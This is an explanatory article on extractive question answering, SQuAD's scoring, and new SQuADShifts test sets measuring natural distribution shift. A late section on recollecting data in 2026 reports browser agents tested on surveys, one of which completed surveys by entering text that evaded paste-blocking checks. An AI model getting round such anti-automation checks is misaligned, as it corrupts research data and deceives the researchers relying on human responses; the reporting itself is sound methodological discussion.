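# Natural distribution shift in extractive question answering: new test sets built the SQuAD way

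## What extractive question answering is and how SQuAD scores it

Extractive question answering is a natural language processing task in which a program answers a question about a passage by selecting a span, meaning one or more consecutive words, from that passage. Researchers use the task to test reading comprehension, and for several years their standard test was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a collection of more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs.

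Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced the dataset in *SQuAD* and illustrated the task with a short passage on precipitation. According to the passage, precipitation is condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". Its main forms include "drizzle, rain, sleet, snow, graupel and hail", and it forms when droplets collide with other drops or with ice crystals "within a cloud". One question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer span is "gravity". The passage doesn't explicitly state a cause, so a reader has to infer it from "under". Another question asks for a main form of precipitation besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail. A reader can find the answer, "graupel", by comparing the two lists, without knowing what graupel is. The last question, "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?", has the answer "within a cloud". It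 shares so many words with one sentence of the passage that word matching alone is almost enough to find the answer.

A 120-word passage contains 7,260 possible spans. Rajpurkar and colleagues limited their first model, a logistic regression on hand-built features, to spans that were grammatical phrases. The model found the right sentence 79.3% of the time but gave the exact answer for only about 40% of the questions, so most of the difficulty was in placing the span's boundaries.

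### How Stanford built the dataset

Before SQuAD, researchers had to choose between small reading tests with questions written by people and large ones with questions generated by software. MCTest, which used children's stories, had 2,640 questions. A set built from CNN and Daily Mail stories had 1.4 million, made by blanking out names in news summaries. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted a large set of questions written by people. They took the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank (a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page), sampled 536 at random and extracted 23,215 paragraphs.

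Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, then had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the answer to each. They were asked to use their own words and encouraged to write hard questions, and the interface blocked copying and pasting. For the evaluation questions, additional workers saw the paragraph and the question and marked the shortest span that answered it, so each of these questions has at least three reference answers, which do not always agree.

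In the development set, dates and other numbers make up about a fifth of the answers, names about a third, and common noun phrases such as "property damage" nearly another third. The rest are adjectives, verb phrases and whole clauses. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 questions by hand and found that 13.6% required a reader to combine several sentences.

SQuAD is split by article, with 80% of the articles for training and 10% each for development and testing, so no article appears in two parts. The test questions therefore concern articles the model never trained on, but those articles come from the same list as the training articles, and the same pool of workers wrote the questions. Version 1.1, which the research on distribution shift uses, has 10,570 development questions and 9,533 test questions. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives the number of training questions as 87,599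 in the *SQuAD* documentation it publishes with its reading-comprehension software. Every question in version 1.1 has an answer in its passage. Version 2.0 later added more than 50,000 questions that their passages don't answer.

Stanford released the development set with its answers but kept the test set secret. A team that wanted an official score had to submit its model, and Stanford ran it and posted the result on a public leaderboard. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017), in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*, counted over 17 teams in the first ten months. CodaLab, the platform that handled the submissions, preserved the models in working order, so Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, could run more than 100 of them on new questions with the original weights and settings.

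### Exact match and F1

SQuAD has two scores. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer is identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Before either comparison, the official script puts both answers in lower case and deletes punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the", so "the World Music Awards" is an exact match for "World Music Awards".

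Write $\hat a$ for the model's answer after this clean-up and $a$ for a reference answer, and let $c$ be the number of words they have in common, counting repeated words as often as they occur in both. Precision is the share of the model's words that belong to the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that the model included:

$$P = \frac{c}{|\hat a|}, \qquad R = \frac{c}{|a|}, \qquad v(a,\hat a) = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

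The last quantity, the harmonic mean of the two, is the F1 of a single pair of answers, and it is zero when they share no word. For a test set of $N$ questions, where question $k$ has reference answers $a_k^1, a_k^2, \dots$, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{EM} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\max_i \mathbb{1}[\hat a_k = a_k^i], \qquad \mathrm{F1} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\max_i v(a_k^i,\hat a_k)$$

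where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. The maximum means that only the closest reference answer counts.

Miller and colleagues gave their crowdworkers instructions that include a passage about the singer Beyoncé. One question is about the event where Beyoncé gave Michael Jackson a tribute award, and the reference answer is "World Music Awards". Suppose a model marks "World Music Awards in 2006". Three of the five words in the model's answer are in the reference, so precision is 3/5. All three reference words are in the model's answer, so recall is 1. F1 is then 2 × 0.6 × 1 / 1.6 = 0.75, and EM is 0. If a second worker had marked the longer span as the answer, the model would have scored 1 on both measures. Extra reference answers can raise a score but never lower it, so scores on two test sets are comparable only if the sets supply about the same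 number of reference answers.

Most readers would accept the longer answer, so F1 is the fairer measure in such cases. But F1 counts matching words without regard to their meaning. If the reference is "19 October 1512" and a model answers "19 October 1513", the year is wrong, but the answer still gets an F1 of 0.67.

### How a model marks a span

BERT, a neural network that Google researchers published in 2018, shows the procedure in its simplest form. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, feed the question and the passage into the network as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token $i$ the network produces a vector $T_i$, a list of numbers that depends on the text to both sides of that token. For SQuAD the authors add only two more vectors, $S$ for the start of the answer and $E$ for its end. The dot product $S \cdot T_i$ is token $i$'s score as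 a starting point, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one over the passage:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

The vector $E$ gives the end probabilities in the same way. The model answers with the span from $i$ to $j$, with $j \ge i$, that has the highest sum $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$. Fine-tuning trains the model further on SQuAD's training questions, adjusting $S$, $E$ and every weight in the network to make the correct start and end more probable. With this procedure, the model cannot decline to answer, so it returns the highest-scoring span even on an unfamiliar kind of text.

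Most of the older models on the leaderboard end by making the same two predictions. Successive generations differed in how they computed the vectors, and above all in how much text they were trained on before SQuAD.

BiDAF, from late 2016, had very little such preparation. *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that starts from ready-made word vectors, in which a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. The model calculates a similarity between every word of the passage and every word of the question. It uses these similarities to weight the question words for each passage word and to pick out the passage words closest to the question. Without the weighting of question words, F1 on the development set fell from 77.3 to 67.7. The model has about 2.6 million weights.

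A year later, *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, a set of word vectors that change with the surrounding sentence. The vectors come from a language model trained on about 30 million sentences to predict the next word and, running backwards, the previous one. The researchers froze the language model's weights and fed its vectors into an improved version of BiDAF. Test F1 rose from 81.1 to 85.8 with no change to the SQuAD data.

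BERT went further by fine-tuning the pretrained network itself. Its larger version has 340 million weights. Devlin and colleagues first trained it to fill in masked words in 3.3 billion words of text from books and English Wikipedia, which is also the source of SQuAD's passages. The text included no collection of newspaper articles, forum posts or product reviews. They also fine-tuned their leaderboard entries on TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset, before SQuAD, but this added at most 0.4 F1. XLNet, a later pretrained network from Google Brain and Carnegie Mellon University, scored highest of the models that Miller and colleagues tested.

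The leaderboard entries below are all single models, not ensembles that average several models. Match-LSTM, from Singapore Management University, was among the first neural networks on the leaderboard. LUKE is a pretrained model from a Japanese group.

| Date of entry | Model | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Match-LSTM | 60.5 | 70.7 |
| November 2016 | BiDAF | 68.0 | 77.3 |
| November 2017 | BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 78.6 | 85.8 |
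| October 2018 | BERT | 85.1 | 91.8 |
| May 2019 | XLNet | 89.9 | 95.1 |
| April 2020 | LUKE | 90.2 | 95.4 |

In September 2018 an ensemble from Microsoft Research Asia passed the human score of 91.2 F1 that Stanford lists at the top of its leaderboard, which Miller and colleagues later found to be a low bar. After XLNet there was little room for improvement. A model from LG took first place on the version 1.1 leaderboard in July 2021 with 95.7 F1, and the contest is no longer active.

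### Natural shift and adversarial change

A gain of 24 F1 points in under three years shows that models became much better at answering SQuAD's test questions. For two reasons, it is weaker evidence that they became better at finding answers in text generally.

One problem is the repeated use of the same test set. If a team tries twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score, that score is partly luck, and other teams then build on the selected model. Over several years this can inflate scores without anyone cheating. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, and testing models on new questions of exactly the same kind would reveal it.

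The other is that the test questions come from the same source as the training questions, which is called being in-distribution. People who use such a system will also give it text from elsewhere. In a natural distribution shift, the test data come from different real text, and nobody has altered or picked examples to defeat a model. Miller and colleagues give an example from the New York Times. The writer recalls the large families of the old neighbourhood and mentions that Robert F. Kennedy had 11 children and was himself "the seventh of nine". The question is how many kids Kennedy had. A careless reader could answer "nine", though the journalist didn't include that number to mislead anyone.

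An adversarial test set contains passages or questions that someone wrote or selected to make models fail. For example, someone could add an invented sentence to the Kennedy passage giving the number of children another politician had. The right answer would stay the same, but a model might pick the wrong number. Robin Jia and Percy Liang attacked SQuAD models in 2017 with added sentences of roughly this kind. Adversarial examples are defined by how they came about, so they need not be harder for people than natural ones. "Natural" here describes only the passages. Paid workers wrote the questions with the answer in front of them, and people who truly want to know something may ask differently.

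Miller and colleagues tested for both problems by repeating SQuAD's collection procedure on new Wikipedia articles and on text from the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon. The first question is whether models score as well on the new test sets as on the original and, if not, whether their scores fall in a regular way. If the models lie close to one line when the new score is plotted against the old, a SQuAD score would still predict performance elsewhere, and a model far above the line would stand out as unusually robust. Humans have to take the same tests, because if they lose as many points as the models do, the new questions may simply be harder or their reference answers less reliable. It also matters whether adversarially built test sets lead to the same conclusions about the same models. If so, a researcher could write attacks instead of paying for new data, but otherwise a model's resistance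 to attacks is poor evidence of how well it will answer questions about newspaper articles.

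## Collecting a new test set under the original SQuAD protocol

Miller and colleagues wanted to change only the text that models read. They therefore repeated each step that Rajpurkar and colleagues had taken in 2016, where possible with the original code, which the Stanford team gave them. The four resulting test sets are called SQuADShifts. One of them, New-Wiki, again uses text from Wikipedia and serves as a control. If models scored much lower on it, either their SQuAD scores were inflated or the repetition had gone wrong.

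### Choosing the passages

For New-Wiki, the researchers drew 48 articles at random from the list of 10,000 that Stanford had used, leaving out any article in SQuAD's training or development data. Wikipedia articles change over time, so the researchers used the versions from around 16 June 2016, when SQuAD first came out. They then used Stanford's code to extract the paragraphs and remove images, figures and tables.

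Miller and colleagues next subsampled the paragraphs so that their lengths in characters had the same distribution as SQuAD's. Length matters because doubling the number of words in a passage roughly quadruples the number of spans a model could wrongly choose. Applying Stanford's published rule of discarding every paragraph under 500 characters would not have reproduced SQuAD's lengths, because Stanford adopted the rule midway through its collection and SQuAD also contains shorter paragraphs.

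Each of the other sources needed some preparation of its own:

- **New York Times.** The researchers sampled from all articles published in 2015, took each page from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine and removed articles in foreign languages. Newspaper paragraphs are much shorter than Wikipedia's, and subsampling alone would have favoured unusually long ones. They therefore joined some paragraphs to the one that followed, choosing which at random, and matched the lengths afterwards.
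- **Reddit.** They sampled posts from all of the site's forums in January 2016, kept those marked "safe for work" and removed the remaining inappropriate ones by hand. Each passage is a post's title followed by its body, without formatting codes and with a placeholder word for every link.
- **Amazon.** They sampled reviews in the "Home and Kitchen" category from a collection that other researchers had released in 2015. The set covers only this category, so it may not represent reviews of books or films.

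All of this text dates from mid-2016 or earlier, so a lower score can't be due to events or vocabulary that arose after SQuAD. Passage lengths match exactly only in characters. Passages from Reddit posts and Amazon reviews have slightly more words because their words are shorter.

### Collecting the questions and answers

Miller and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. As in 2016, workers had to live in the United States or Canada, have completed at least 1,000 tasks and have had 97% of their work accepted. Stanford had paid $9 an hour, and Miller and colleagues paid $9.60 to adjust for inflation up to 2019.

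As at Stanford, one worker had about four minutes to write up to five questions and their answers for each paragraph. The instructions were also Stanford's, including the passage about Beyoncé with examples of good and bad questions. The bad examples include a question with unclear pronouns, one that asks both where and when, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and a question whose answer is a list of nine singers. They discourage long answers and double questions, both of which would make F1 harder to interpret. Workers given newspaper articles or reviews saw the same biographical example, which probably steered questions about every source towards short facts.

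At least two other workers then answered each question without seeing the first answer. This gives the new sets about as many reference answers per question as SQuAD has, which keeps the scores comparable. The pace may have differed a little, because Rajpurkar and colleagues recommended answering five questions in two minutes, while Miller and colleagues asked for one minute per question.

At these rates, collecting 10,000 questions takes about 470 hours and costs roughly $4,500 in wages, if every paragraph yields five questions and the researchers discard nothing. Most of the money pays for the additional answers.

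Finally, Miller and colleagues applied SQuAD's own cleaning steps. They made the spacing of answers consistent, filtered out malformed answers and dropped every document left with an average of fewer than two questions per paragraph. The last step probably removes the posts and reviews with the fewest facts to ask about.

| Test set | Articles, posts or reviews | Questions | Questions per document |
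|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD development | 48 | 10,570 | 220 |
| SQuAD test | 46 | 9,533 | 207 |
| New-Wiki | 48 | 7,938 | 165 |
| New York Times | 797 | 10,065 | 13 |
| Reddit | 1,969 | 9,803 | 5 |
| Amazon | 1,909 | 9,885 | 5 |

The last column shows that New-Wiki's 7,938 questions concern only 48 topics, so a few unusually hard articles could shift its average more than you would expect from the number of questions. The Reddit and Amazon sets each draw their questions from nearly 2,000 documents.

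Automatic cleaning leaves some bad questions, so the researchers checked how much these mattered on New-Wiki and Amazon. They accepted a question without inspection if all three workers had given the same answer, and read another 1,894 questions from New-Wiki and 1,839 from Amazon. They deleted 85 of the New-Wiki questions and removed faulty answers from 444 more. For Amazon, they deleted 46 and removed faulty answers from 282 more. On the checked subsets, the models' average F1 was 0.86 points higher for New-Wiki and 0.09 points lower for Amazon. Faulty questions therefore can't account for a large drop on Amazon.

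### Where the copy departs from the original

Miller and colleagues report two changes to Stanford's procedure. First, they recruited workers directly on Mechanical Turk, because Daemo, the crowdsourcing platform Stanford had used, had shut down. Daemo had itself drawn on Mechanical Turk. Second, they gave each worker at most five paragraphs at a time, because workers preferred smaller jobs, whereas Stanford had offered whole articles. SQuAD's articles average 43 paragraphs, so one person could write about 200 questions on a single subject. In the new sets, a job yields at most 25 questions, and more people write the questions on a long article. Either change could have altered the questions, and the scores on New-Wiki test whether they did.

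No protocol could have kept the questions the same, because they depend on the passages. An encyclopedia paragraph about rain may prompt a question about where droplets collide, while a review of a frying pan may prompt one about what the buyer thought of the handle. Amazon's answers include more adjective phrases than SQuAD's, and the New York Times set has more names of people. The researchers also labelled 192 questions from each set by hand. On SQuAD, 8.3% of the questions required outside knowledge to connect their wording with the passage, compared with 18.8% on Amazon and 20.3% on Reddit. The share requiring several sentences was 8.9% on SQuAD and 16.7% on both Amazon and the New York Times.

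Such labels depend on who assigns them. Rajpurkar and colleagues had put the share of SQuAD questions that require reasoning over several sentences at 13.6%, so the percentages are comparable only within one team's labelling. Still, the difference between SQuAD and the two informal sources in how many questions require outside knowledge is too large to be due to chance in sampling.

The experiment therefore measures the whole effect of changing the source, including the effect of the questions that the new text prompts people to ask. It doesn't show how a model would do if the style of prose changed but the questions stayed the same. The whole effect is more useful for deciding whether to use a SQuAD model on product reviews, but it isn't enough to explain a drop in performance.

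### Why change only the source text

Researchers had tested question-answering models on unfamiliar data before, usually by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another. The largest such test was a 2019 competition, described in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019). Teams trained their systems on six datasets, including SQuAD, and the organisers tested them on twelve others. Every dataset has questions answered by a span of text, but the datasets differ in many other ways, as a comparison of SQuAD with five of the held-out sets shows.

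| Dataset | Who or what produced the questions | Passages | Average passage length (tokens) | Questions written from the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | 137 | Yes |
| BioASQ | Biomedical experts | Scientific abstracts | 248 | No |
| DuoRC | Crowdworkers | Film plots | 681 | No |
| RACE | Exam writers | English exams for Chinese pupils | 349 | Yes |
| RelationExtraction | Templates | Wikipedia | 30 | No |
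| QAST | English speakers | Transcribed lectures | 298 | Yes |

RelationExtraction uses Wikipedia, as SQuAD does, so if a SQuAD model does badly on it, the cause must be the template questions, the very short passages or some other difference in how the dataset was built. For DuoRC, one group of workers wrote questions from a film's Wikipedia summary and another answered them from its IMDb summary, so the question and the passage often use different words for the same event. A low score on DuoRC could come from the subject, the passage length or this mismatch in wording.

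Converting the datasets to one format added more differences. RACE was a multiple-choice test, and the organisers deleted the options, which can leave a question with more than one defensible answer. They also truncated all passages to 800 tokens. Where a dataset gave an answer without marking its position, they counted every occurrence of that answer in the passage as correct.

News text shows most clearly why this matters. *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) collected nearly 120,000 questions about CNN articles. It was one of the competition's training sets, so it isn't among the twelve, but it is often used to test SQuAD models on journalism. The question writers saw only the headline and a few summary points, because the researchers wanted questions from people who were curious about the article but hadn't read it. Other workers then looked for the answers in the full text,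 which is several times as long as a SQuAD passage.

The resulting questions are harder for people too. Four English speakers answered 1,000 questions from each dataset and scored 80.7 F1 on SQuAD and 69.4 on NewsQA. Trischler and colleagues also tried a simple method that picks the sentence sharing the most distinctive words with the question, which found the right sentence for 79.4% of SQuAD's questions and 35.4% of NewsQA's. Even when trained on NewsQA, their neural model scored 50.1 on the same NewsQA questions the people had answered. A model of the same design trained on SQuAD scored 68.5 on the corresponding SQuAD questions.

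So a SQuAD model could lose nearly 20 points on NewsQA even if news text isn't particularly hard for it. The New York Times set removes most of this ambiguity because its question writers wrote their questions while reading passages of SQuAD's usual length. The cleanest comparison is between the New York Times set and New-Wiki, since the same pool of workers produced both at about the same time.

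When a company installs a question-answering system, the documents, the questions and the people asking them usually all change at once. The competition's twelve very different datasets test a system more broadly, which helps someone choosing which one to install. SQuADShifts is more useful for studying how a change of source affects performance.

### Repeating the collection in 2026

Nobody can now follow the protocol exactly, because Amazon Mechanical Turk shut permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Prolific, a recruitment platform aimed at academic research, is the obvious substitute, but its workers have different habits and no Mechanical Turk record to filter on. Switching to Prolific is therefore a bigger change than losing Daemo, which drew on Mechanical Turk workers. A researcher who collects new test sets on Prolific would also need to collect a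 new Wikipedia control set there, because otherwise any difference from the 2020 scores could come from the workers.

Miller and colleagues also did not have to check whether a person had written the questions. A worker today can give the paragraph to a language model and submit its output. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* reports that model-written answers to survey questions are more alike than human ones, and the same may well be true of test questions. The reference answers would also be less reliable. When two workers independently marked the same span in 2019, their agreement was evidence that the answer was right. If both now consult the same chatbot, they will agree on its mistakes, and a model under test will score higher for repeating them.

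Estimates of how many workers use language models to answer vary enormously. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones in mid-2025 and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. In the survey reported in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants said they used language models for open-ended answers. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted to it, but they were asked only about that particular survey. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a more reassuring study, in which Mechanical Turk was the only worrying case, with chatbots apparently completing the survey 16% of the time. The estimates probably differ partly because they count different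 things, such as a person pasting in one paragraph from a chatbot or a program filling in the whole form.

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The figure rose to 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed it.

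Copying and pasting is the most useful sign so far that someone used a model. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, and anyone who had pasted something for every open question. They also counted people who admitted using a model. They could not confirm who had used one, so their percentages are estimates of suspected use.

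Their rule would need adapting for SQuAD, where the average question is about 11 tokens long and a ten-word minimum would miss many pasted questions. The SQuAD interface blocks copying from the passage, so a worker who wants a chatbot's help would probably take a screenshot. Any paste into the question box is therefore worth recording, however short. Answers are harder to monitor because workers highlight them, and a highlight looks the same whether the worker or a chatbot chose the answer.

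Fast completion is a doubtful sign of language-model use. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed such use, 28 cited unusually fast completion as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin flagged had a longer median time than the rest, about ten minutes versus six, a difference that was not statistically significant. Automatic detectors of machine-written text are unreliable even on long passages, and a single question contains very little text to analyze.

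Prevention has also had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, the number flagged fell from four in 50 to none, a change that could easily be chance. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) found that such requests led workers to include fewer of the essential keywords in a summarising task. With copy and paste blocked on Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin judged 29.4% of responses to be of low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, and 13.7% arrived without keystroke data, possibly because those participants had disabled the tracking code.

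Software agents that operate a web browser may defeat these measures altogether. Xu and Malkin tested three in February 2026. Google's Gemini agent refused every survey. Anthropic's Claude agent refused whenever the survey asked for human answers only, but it completed 18 of 30 surveys that only blocked pasting, because it entered text without triggering a paste. In some cases, agents refused because surveys ask for personal opinions. Writing a reading-comprehension question doesn't involve an opinion, so agents may be less likely to refuse.

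The safest course is to have people write the questions under supervision. At about 470 hours for 10,000 questions, three full-time annotators could finish in a month. But three people would phrase questions in far fewer ways than a crowd does, and New-Wiki would no longer be a suitable control. A compromise is to collect most of the set online, clearly asking workers not to use AI and recording every paste, while supervised annotators write a few hundred questions on the same passages. If models score about the same on both parts, undetected machine-written questions are unlikely to have distorted the result much.

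Velutharambath and colleagues recommend analysing the data both with and without the suspicious responses, because any filter will remove some honest work and miss some dishonest work. Miller and colleagues did much the same with their hand-checked subsets. Anyone who repeats the collection will also need passages that weren't in the training data of current language models, which rules out most text from 2016.

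## Checking the new sets against fresh Wikipedia questions and human readers

BERT-Large Baseline, a BERT entry on the SQuAD leaderboard, scores 92.7 F1 on SQuAD's test questions and 80.8 on the questions about Amazon reviews. The 11.9-point drop could come from the switch to reviews, adaptive overfitting, harder questions or less careful reference answers. To separate these causes, Miller and colleagues used two controls. They tested the models on New-Wiki and answered questions themselves as human readers.

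### Splitting a drop into three gaps

Let $L$ be a model's loss, which can be 100 minus its F1, so that lower is better. $S$ is the SQuAD test set and $D$ is the population behind it, meaning all the questions that Stanford's procedure could have produced. $S'$ and $D'$ are the new test set and its population. Miller and colleagues split the difference between the two losses with a formula from earlier work on image recognition:

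$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The equation is always true, because $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ cancel. For BERT-Large Baseline on the Amazon set, the left side is 7.3 − 19.2 = −11.9.

The adaptivity gap, $L_S - L_D$, compares a model's loss on the test questions with its loss on the whole population of such questions. Adaptive overfitting makes it negative. The distribution gap, $L_D - L_{D'}$, measures the effect of moving from one population of questions to another, so it is the gap that shows how a change of source affects a model. The generalization gap, $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$, comes from random sampling of the new questions. It should be small, since nobody chose or tuned a model using those questions.

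Miller and colleagues report an average 95% confidence interval of ±0.6 F1 for New-Wiki. This interval is calculated as if the questions were independent, but they come from only 48 articles. Even a correlation of 0.02 between scores on questions from the same article would double the interval to about ±1.2 under the usual correction for clustered samples. But an unusually hard set of articles would lower most models' scores together, so their ranking would change little.

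Researchers can measure only the left side of the equation, and they can't tell from a single model's score which gap is responsible. Suppose overfitting had inflated a model's SQuAD score by three points and the New-Wiki questions were three points easier. The model would score the same on both sets, and nobody would notice either problem. With more than 100 models, researchers can tell the two apart, because a difference in difficulty affects old and recent models alike, while overfitting mostly affects recent ones, whose designers had seen more results from the test set.

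### Why overfitting would bend the curve

If models had stopped improving at a true score of 90, and every later gain came from picking versions that happened to score well on SQuAD, then SQuAD scores would keep rising to 95 while scores on fresh questions stayed near 90. On a plot of new scores against old ones, the points would follow a straight line for the weaker models and then flatten out.

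In theory the effect could be large. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) shows that a designer who sees the scores of all earlier models on a test set of $N$ questions can, by the $i$-th model, gain an amount that grows like $\sqrt{i/N}$ without learning anything about the task. With 100 models and 9,533 questions, the square root is 0.10, or roughly ten percentage points, although the formula leaves out a constant factor. To gain this much, the designer has to cheat deliberately by submitting random answers and combining the ones that score well.

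Honest competition exploits luck much less efficiently, and the task itself may make overfitting harder. Studies cited in *The Benchmark Lottery* found that a test with many possible answers is harder to overfit, and a SQuAD passage has thousands of possible spans. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers another explanation, which is that competing models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so trying 100 of them gives far fewer than 100 independent chances of a lucky score.

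### Scores on New-Wiki

The models' New-Wiki scores rise almost linearly with their SQuAD scores. The fitted line has a slope of 0.92, so an extra point on SQuAD goes with an extra 0.92 points on New-Wiki. The line accounts for 99% of the variation in New-Wiki scores ($R^2 = 0.99$). On average, the models score 1.5 F1 points lower on New-Wiki than on SQuAD.

| Model | SQuAD test F1 | New-Wiki F1 (95% interval) | Loss |
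|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 (91.9 to 92.8) | 2.7 |
| SpanBERT | 94.6 | 92.3 (91.8 to 92.8) | 2.3 |
| BERT-Large Baseline | 92.7 | 90.8 (90.3 to 91.3) | 1.9 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 (83.1 to 84.5) | 2.1 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 (75.7 to 77.3) | 0.7 |
| Match-LSTM | 73.7 | 73.4 (72.5 to 74.3) | 0.3 |

SpanBERT is a BERT variant from Facebook and the University of Washington, and AllenNLP BiDAF is a version of BiDAF from a widely used software library. The losses are calculated from unrounded scores, so XLNet's is 2.7 rather than 2.8.

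An $R^2$ of 0.99 is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the models range from 55 to 95 F1 and a straight line easily fits points spread that widely. Overfitting would show up mainly among the highest-scoring models. From Original BERT Large Cased to XLNet, SQuAD scores rise by 3.8 points and New-Wiki scores by 2.7. From BERT-uncased to XLNet, they rise by 3.2 and 3.0. So the best models were still improving on fresh questions, though perhaps not quite as fast as on the leaderboard.

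Miller and colleagues also compared scores on SQuAD's development set with scores on its hidden test set. Teams could check their models against the public development answers as often as they liked, so any overfitting should be worse there. The slope was 0.97, and all but three models scored about the same on both sets. The exceptions were XLNet-123++ and two versions of Common-sense Governed BERT-123, which their developer confirmed had trained directly on the development set. The comparison can therefore detect models that have seen the answers. On New-Wiki, the three scored between 1.8 and 2.6 points lower than on the hidden test set, which is typical for models of their strength.

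These checks can't detect every unfair advantage. BERT's earlier training on English Wikipedia, for example, may help it equally on SQuAD and New-Wiki.

Other benchmarks have held up similarly. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reviews evidence from new test sets that researchers built for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, mostly because the new images differed slightly from the old ones. The same paper points out that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every model on the test set itself. SQuAD doesn't isolate it either, because Stanford kept the test answers secret. The New-Wiki result therefore applies to a benchmark with hidden test answers, and one with public answers could fare worse.

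### Why stronger models lose slightly more

A slope of 0.92 still means that XLNet loses two points more than AllenNLP BiDAF, which some researchers would count against the models. *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (2022) tests programs that find names in text on a new version of a 20-year-old test set, and treats a slope above 1 as the sign that there is no adaptive overfitting. It found a slope of 2.73. New-Wiki's slope is slightly too low to meet that criterion.

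One case in the results looks like real overfitting. Yuanfudao, a Chinese education company, submitted several versions of a model called MARS during 2018. The single-model versions from January, May, June and September scored 84.7, 88.9, 89.2 and 89.5 on SQuAD, and 1.4, 2.1, 2.2 and 3.9 points lower on New-Wiki. The September version was 0.3 points better than the June version on SQuAD but about 1.4 points worse on New-Wiki. It was also worse on the other three new sets. This is what you would expect if a team had tuned its model too closely to SQuAD, though a technical fault could have the same effect.

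MARS is not typical, though. If overfitting were general, later submissions should lose steadily more points, and they don't. SpanBERT, from July 2019, lost 2.3 points. The ensemble Interactive AoA Reader, with a SQuAD score of only 85.3, lost 3.0, and RQA+IDR, one of the weakest models, lost 3.8.

Unreliable reference answers are a better explanation of the general pattern. Suppose that 8% of New-Wiki's questions are so ambiguous that every model averages 65 F1 on them, and that each model matches its SQuAD score on the rest. A model that scores 95 on SQuAD would lose 0.08 × (95 − 65) = 2.4 points, and one that scores 77 would lose 0.08 × (77 − 65) ≈ 1.0. The slope would be 0.92 without any overfitting. These numbers are invented, but the resulting losses are close to the real ones. A weaker model loses less on ambiguous questions because it would often have answered clear ones wrong too.

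Several of Miller and colleagues' results point the same way:

- Models lost proportionally less on questions where the workers agreed on the answer.
- Hand-cleaning recovered 0.86 of the 1.5 points that models lost on average. The checked subset had only 5,574 questions, so some of the gain may come from which questions it contained.
- Exact match fell by an average of 4.6 points on New-Wiki, three times as much as F1. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from where the workers placed the boundaries of their answers.

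The researchers also labelled 3.6% of a New-Wiki sample and 1.6% of a SQuAD sample as ambiguous. Each sample had 192 questions, so these figures represent seven questions and three, too few to show that ambiguity is more common in New-Wiki.

If faulty questions are the cause, careful human readers should lose points on New-Wiki as well.

### Three readers take the same tests

The graduate students and the postdoctoral researcher among the paper's four authors took the tests. Each first answered 500 practice questions from SQuAD's training set and compared their answers with the reference answers to learn things such as how much detail a SQuAD answer usually includes. They then answered about 1,000 questions from each of the new sets and from SQuAD's development set, using the same interface as the crowdworkers.

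| Test set | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (development) | 94.9 (93.8 to 96.0) | 94.9 (93.8 to 96.0) | 95.6 (94.5 to 96.6) | 95.1 |
| New-Wiki | 92.5 (91.1 to 93.8) | 92.4 (91.0 to 93.8) | 92.3 (90.8 to 93.8) | 92.4 |
| New York Times | 95.0 (93.9 to 96.1) | 96.3 (95.4 to 97.1) | 93.7 (92.4 to 95.0) | 95.0 |
| Reddit | 92.4 (91.1 to 93.7) | 92.6 (91.3 to 93.9) | 91.7 (90.2 to 93.2) | 92.2 |
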